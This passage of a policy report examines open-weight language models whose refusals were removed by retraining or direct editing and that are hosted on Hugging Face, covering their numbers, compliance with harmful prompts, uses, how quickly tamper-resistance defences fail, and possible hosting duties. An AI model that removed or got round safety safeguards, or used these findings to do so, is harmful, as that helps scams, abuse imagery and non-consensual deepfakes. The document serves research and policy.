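| Lin and colleagues | To March 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
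| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | Repositories that matched keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original modified models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Compressed copies of modified models | 8,164 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models modified by direct editing | Over 6,000 |

The upward trend is more certain than any of the totals. 10a Labs found about 89 new originals per month before an automated tool for removing refusals appeared in late 2025, and about 338 per month afterwards. Some of the rise could come from the tool's products being easier to find, but that probably doesn't explain an increase this large. Noam Schwartz of the security company Alice told NPR that work that once needed a senior data scientist can now be done on a $400 laptop.

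These models are still a small part of what Hugging Face offers. The site has more than 3 million models, according to Huang's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). The 12,182 originals, copies and merges that 10a Labs found are about 0.4% of them.

### How they respond to harmful requests

Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 prompts, covering subjects such as fraud, disinformation and evading regulation. The modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. The results varied between models, with standard deviations of 11.4 and 12.0 percentage points, so the standard error of the difference is

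√(11.4² / 20 + 12.0² / 5) ≈ 5.9 points.

The gap of 60.8 points is about ten times that, so it isn't luck. But the sample wasn't random. Sokhansanj picked leading examples from each model family, favouring large and recent ones, and left out models that didn't look modified. The 80% figure may therefore be wrong for the other 8,588 repositories, and the test can't show how many of them had lost any safeguards.

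The unmodified group had only five models, so a single model could change its average a great deal. A DeepSeek model complied with 39% of the prompts, while the other four averaged about 14%. The two groups also weren't before-and-after pairs of the same models, so some of the gap could reflect differences between model families.

Lin and colleagues compared modified models with the originals. Models retrained to remove refusals answered 77.6% of harmful prompts, compared with 20.6% for the original models. For models edited directly, the figures were 68.0% and 12.5%. Compression made little difference, which suggests that the thousands of compressed copies behave much like the models they were made from. The researchers counted a response as an answer if it contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases, so an evasive reply could count as compliance. However, the difference was also large when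 two language models scored the responses for harmfulness.

Sokhansanj's "unsafe" prompts vary widely. Some test Chinese rules on social stability, and a model that answers those may only be doing what Perplexity wanted from R1. The results for requests for harmful instructions, such as how to write a phishing message, are easier to interpret. Compliance with these requests rose from almost nothing to more than 75%, though a compliance score doesn't show whether the instructions would work.

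### Who downloads and uses them

By September 2025, the repositories in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million recorded downloads, slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular unmodified model. Hugging Face counts downloads for each repository but publishes no figures for individual users. The count can exceed the number of users, since someone who downloads the same model to a new cloud computer every morning would add 365 downloads in a year. It can also be too low, because a single download can serve a whole company and about 10% of the repositories had no download figures.

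The top five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads, and the top 20 supplied 85.8%. The study's abstract attributes the 60.6% to the top 5% of accounts, but that must be an error, because 5% of the 1,303 accounts is about 65, and the top 65 can't have a smaller share than the top 20.

Apps are slightly better evidence of use, because someone had to build them. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use, recommend or default to a refusal-removed model, and its classifier labelled 25% of them explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review an earlier sample of 229 such projects, and they found only 14 (6%) designed for malicious services. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling, which many people wouldn't call malicious if it involved only adults.

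The percentages differ partly because they are based on different definitions. 10a Labs included apps for hacking, fraud and malware, and any whose content specifically exploits the missing safeguards. A project's description doesn't show whether anyone uses it, and the average project in 10a Labs' sample had only seven stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark.

Lin and colleagues found the clearest evidence of criminal interest in models without safeguards. They collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums, and 32 were about such models. Twenty promoted apps, and in the others experienced users explained how to build one. They also found 52 web services running on such models. One, which offers erotic role-play, had more than 14,000 active users and had reportedly hosted prompts involving child sexual abuse. Its operators had started removing those prompts, but some users were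 finding ways around the rules.

All of this concerns text models, and image models are a separate and probably worse problem. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People often modify an image model to teach it something new, such as a particular person's face, so a count of models without refusals would miss many of these modified models.

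### How much harm removal adds

A forum post shows that somebody wanted a modified model, and an app shows that somebody built something with one, but neither shows that a victim would have been safer if the model hadn't existed. A scammer might instead have used a search engine, an unmodified model with a misleading prompt, or a base model.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) use *marginal risk* to mean the risk a model adds beyond existing alternatives. A model that only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere adds very little. They note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such alternatives, which is a serious gap in the case for strict rules.

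For scams, a study could give two groups of volunteers the same task, such as drafting a fraudulent message to a consenting test audience, and let only one group use a modified model. The difference in how many people each group deceived would estimate the added harm. Compliance rates can't replace such a study, because a model could answer 80% of requests with answers no better than a web search. That model would add mainly convenience and privacy, though both could matter to a criminal.

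Future modified models may also pose more risk than today's. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of modified models had between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models. Most individuals can't currently afford the hardware to run the largest models, but a well-funded group could run one and sell access. According to 10a Labs, at least one company already sells access to smaller models modified to remove refusals.

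### Whether developers can make safeguards last

A developer can try to protect a model's tendency to refuse and its lack of knowledge about dangerous subjects. The refusals are much easier to remove. Tse and colleagues point out that training on a small number of harmful examples can be enough.

Researchers have proposed many training methods to make safeguards resist later changes, and they often report that their defences survived thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When others attacked the same kinds of defence, even the best lasted only several hundred steps of retraining, according to Casper and colleagues. The longer-lasting defences tended to make the model worse at everything else. Some methods that appeared to erase dangerous knowledge had only hidden it.

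Filtering a subject out of a model's training data is harder to undo than safety tuning, because the finished model has no knowledge of the subject to recover. Anyone who wants to add that knowledge must teach it from the beginning. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences. In one experiment, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. The resulting model resisted thousands of steps of retraining on biological threats.

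But filtering has three large gaps:

- It works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for simple tendencies such as refusing harmful requests.
- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody supplies, for instance by giving it a textbook to read.
- It is hard to apply to subjects with good and bad uses, such as computer security.

The results of filtering also depend on how the developer does it. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, for which filtering proved ineffective. They also warn that even thousands of steps of retraining may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence that outperforms all earlier ones in the laboratory may still deter few people.

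As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing its safeguards against adversarial retraining before release. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common way to run such tests, covering both deliberate attacks and harmless fine-tuning. It tries a range of settings for each attack, because a defence that survives one setting may fail under another. If developers reported results from a common test, others could at least compare their safeguards.

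Developers can also delay the removal of safety tuning by publishing a model's weights last. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model first, then opened it more widely through an API, and then published the weights. This gives defenders time to prepare, but somebody can retrain the model as soon as the weights are out.

Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, conclude that hosting sites become the natural place to control access after a release. Z.AI publishes open weights, so it benefits when others police access. The conclusion is still reasonable, because hosts control downloads from their own sites after the developer has lost control of the copies.

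### What hosting sites forbid

Hugging Face's content policy bans sexual content involving minors and sexual content made without consent. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* also quotes a requirement that uploaders take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that others could use their files to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The page associates this requirement with Australian users, so it may not apply everywhere.

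Read literally, that duty could rule out many models whose refusals have been removed, since a model that will write anything will presumably write terrorist propaganda. Lin and colleagues go further and treat publishing any such model as a breach of the policy. Hugging Face evidently doesn't enforce the policy that way, because thousands of these models are openly available under names that show their refusals were removed.

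Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* helps to explain this. It bases the rules on consent, both to what users see and to how the site represents people. Such rules suit a model made to produce sexual images of an actress who never agreed to it, but they are a poor fit for a text model without refusals, which depicts nobody and shows nothing until someone downloads it and prompts it.

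GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools* also judges projects by their purpose. It prohibits projects that are designed for or encourage the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or non-consensual sexual images. GitHub considers a project's context, including its configuration and marketing. The rule probably allows a general chatbot without refusals, but it would prohibit the same code if its developer promoted it for making violent extremist propaganda.

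Short of deleting a high-risk model, Hugging Face can make it less visible, ask its publisher to make it private, put it behind a gate that controls who may download it, or disable access. A "Not For All Audiences" tag warns visitors about violent or sexual content.

Lin and colleagues found the tag on 16.5% of the models in their study and took this as the share that Hugging Face had caught breaking its rules. But Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* says the tag can be added to a model's page, so many publishers probably added it themselves. The figure is therefore weak evidence of either strict or lax moderation.

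Enforcement relies heavily on complaints. Anyone can report a repository, and the report opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. The publisher and other users can then respond, but a person who finds a model of her own face may decide not to report it because she doesn't want to draw attention to it.

### What happened when Civitai banned models of real people

In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced under pressure from payment processors that it would ban models of real people. It gave uploaders a short time before removing the models. Users organised an archive and copied the models to Hugging Face. In July, 404 Media reported on the copies in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

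More than a week later the models were still available. Transformer then sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models its reporter had reviewed, and the company removed some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. By 24 July it had not banned the prolific uploaders, and their accounts still offered similar models. The company had told Transformer that it was always working to identify such content and encouraged people to report it.

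These models were made to depict particular people, many of them clearly for sexual images, so they broke an explicit rule. Most refusal-removed models don't break a rule that clearly, and a host that acted slowly in July 2025 is unlikely to have looked harder for those. The case also shows how easily files move between sites. But 404 Media's evidence covers only the models, not how many of Civitai's users followed them. A ban could still be worthwhile if half the users don't follow the models to a new site.

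In a second case, one of the three accounts that made most of the compressed copies in 10a Labs' study disappeared from Hugging Face after March 2026, along with its models. This case is harder to interpret because 10a Labs gives no reason for the removal. 10a Labs reports that duplicates of the account's 936 compressed copies remain elsewhere.

Hosts have reasons to leave up models that have had their refusals removed. Security researchers and others use them legitimately, and the people who retrain models object to anyone deciding centrally what a model should refuse. A reputation for openness also attracts developers, and Huang promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting models "from every model builder" under NVIDIA. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that hosts struggle to find violations among so many uploads.

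### Why the disclosure laws don't help

Laws on marking AI content barely address the removal of safety tuning. Lin and colleagues list California's AI Transparency Act among the laws that regulate language models, but its duty on hosting sites concerns marks on output, not refusals. Once that duty begins in January 2027, a site could not knowingly offer an image model that leaves out the marks, however cautious the model is. The site could still lawfully offer a model that refuses nothing, provided that the model marks its output.

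The EU's marking duty doesn't cover refusals either. However, Tse and colleagues note that retraining can strip a mark built into the weights, so someone who retrains an image model to remove its refusals might also stop it marking pictures. The California rule could then require a site to take the model down because of the lost mark, rather than the lost refusals.

General criminal law may apply to particular uses of a model, and to some models themselves. When Transformer published its article in July 2025, sharing non-consensual sexual images was illegal in the United States and Britain, but neither country had explicitly banned distributing the tools to make them.

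### Four duties a hosting site could have

A law could require hosts to warn people about a modified model, show which model it came from, control who may download it, or remove it.

| Duty | Cost to the host | Risk that models move elsewhere | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Low | Low | Almost none |
| Show ancestry | Low for declared parents, higher for hidden ones | Low | Helpful |
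| Gate | Moderate | Moderate, because copies can escape the gate | Slower access, and less anonymity |
| Remove | High if publishers hide what they did | High | Harmful unless researchers keep access |

Hosting sites could easily add warnings to models whose safety tuning has been removed, because most publishers advertise the missing refusals and software could detect the usual words. Hugging Face already shows visitors the results of scans for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a page by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. A warning would mainly help app builders who picked a model for its speed and hadn't realised that it would answer anything. It wouldn't deter criminals, who might use it to find such models.

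A warning could also cover safeguards lost by accident. If a publisher had retrained a model without testing whether it still refused harmful requests, the model's page could carry a notice. The orchid fine-tuner would have to tick a box, and the firm that built the app would know to run its own tests.

A host that recorded each model's **ancestry** could apply one decision to a whole family of copies. The originals in 10a Labs' study had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, so a host that reviewed the originals and linked the copies to them would make 3,471 decisions instead of more than 11,000. Much of the information already exists. 10a Labs could identify the underlying model family for all but 6.3% of the repositories, though finding the exact parent is harder.

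When a publisher hides which parent model it used, researchers can sometimes infer the parent from the weights. Tse and colleagues warn that people can defeat such methods with some effort. Few have much reason to do so if the only result of detection is a line on the model's page, but more would if detection led to the model's removal. Ancestry records would help researchers study how models spread, and could also preserve the licence terms that publishers now lose.

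**Gates** suit models that are useful for research but would be dangerous if anyone could download them. A host could require an account, a stated purpose or proof of employment at a security company. Somebody has to check the applications, and independent researchers may be refused or unwilling to give their names. A gate also protects only the page it is on. Sokhansanj points out that people who republish a model on Hugging Face needn't keep the original's login requirement, so anyone could download the copy without identifying themselves. A duty to gate models would therefore need ancestry records to work even within one site.

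**Removal** has the strongest effect on what the site itself offers. If Hugging Face had deleted everything from the three largest accounts in 10a Labs' study, 52% of the compressed copies would have disappeared. But the originals would have stayed, and anyone could have compressed them again. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told NPR that he is preparing to keep the tool available if sites start taking such models down.

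A ban would also make the models harder to find, for the host as well as for users. Publishers advertise missing refusals now because nothing happens to them. Once the word "uncensored" led to deletion they would stop using it, and the host would have to test how models behave. Suppose 12,000 of 3 million models lack refusals, and an automatic test catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It would flag 11,400 models correctly and 59,760 by mistake, so only

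11,400 / (11,400 + 59,760) ≈ 16%

of the flagged models would deserve it. A host could improve on this by testing only models that can hold a conversation and reviewing the results by hand, but the review would cost far more than a keyword search. Publishers would need a way to appeal too, especially companies such as Perplexity whose models answer questions that the original avoided for political reasons.

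Taking down models makes more sense when they are built for a plainly criminal purpose, which hosts already forbid. The rule is clear, researchers rarely need the files to be public, and the people harmed are often identifiable. The failure in July 2025 was in enforcing the rule, and a legal deadline for acting on reports would address that more directly than banning a new category of model.

Quick removal matters because other sites copy models from Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues found 33% of the models in their study on at least one of five smaller hosts, whose pages credited Hugging Face as the source. If Hugging Face removes a model the day it appears, those sites may never copy it, but removing it five months later leaves their copies in place. Two of the five hosts, OpenCSG and WiseModel, promised improvements after the researchers told them about the findings. A duty that applied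 only to the largest site would let the others keep the models they had already copied.
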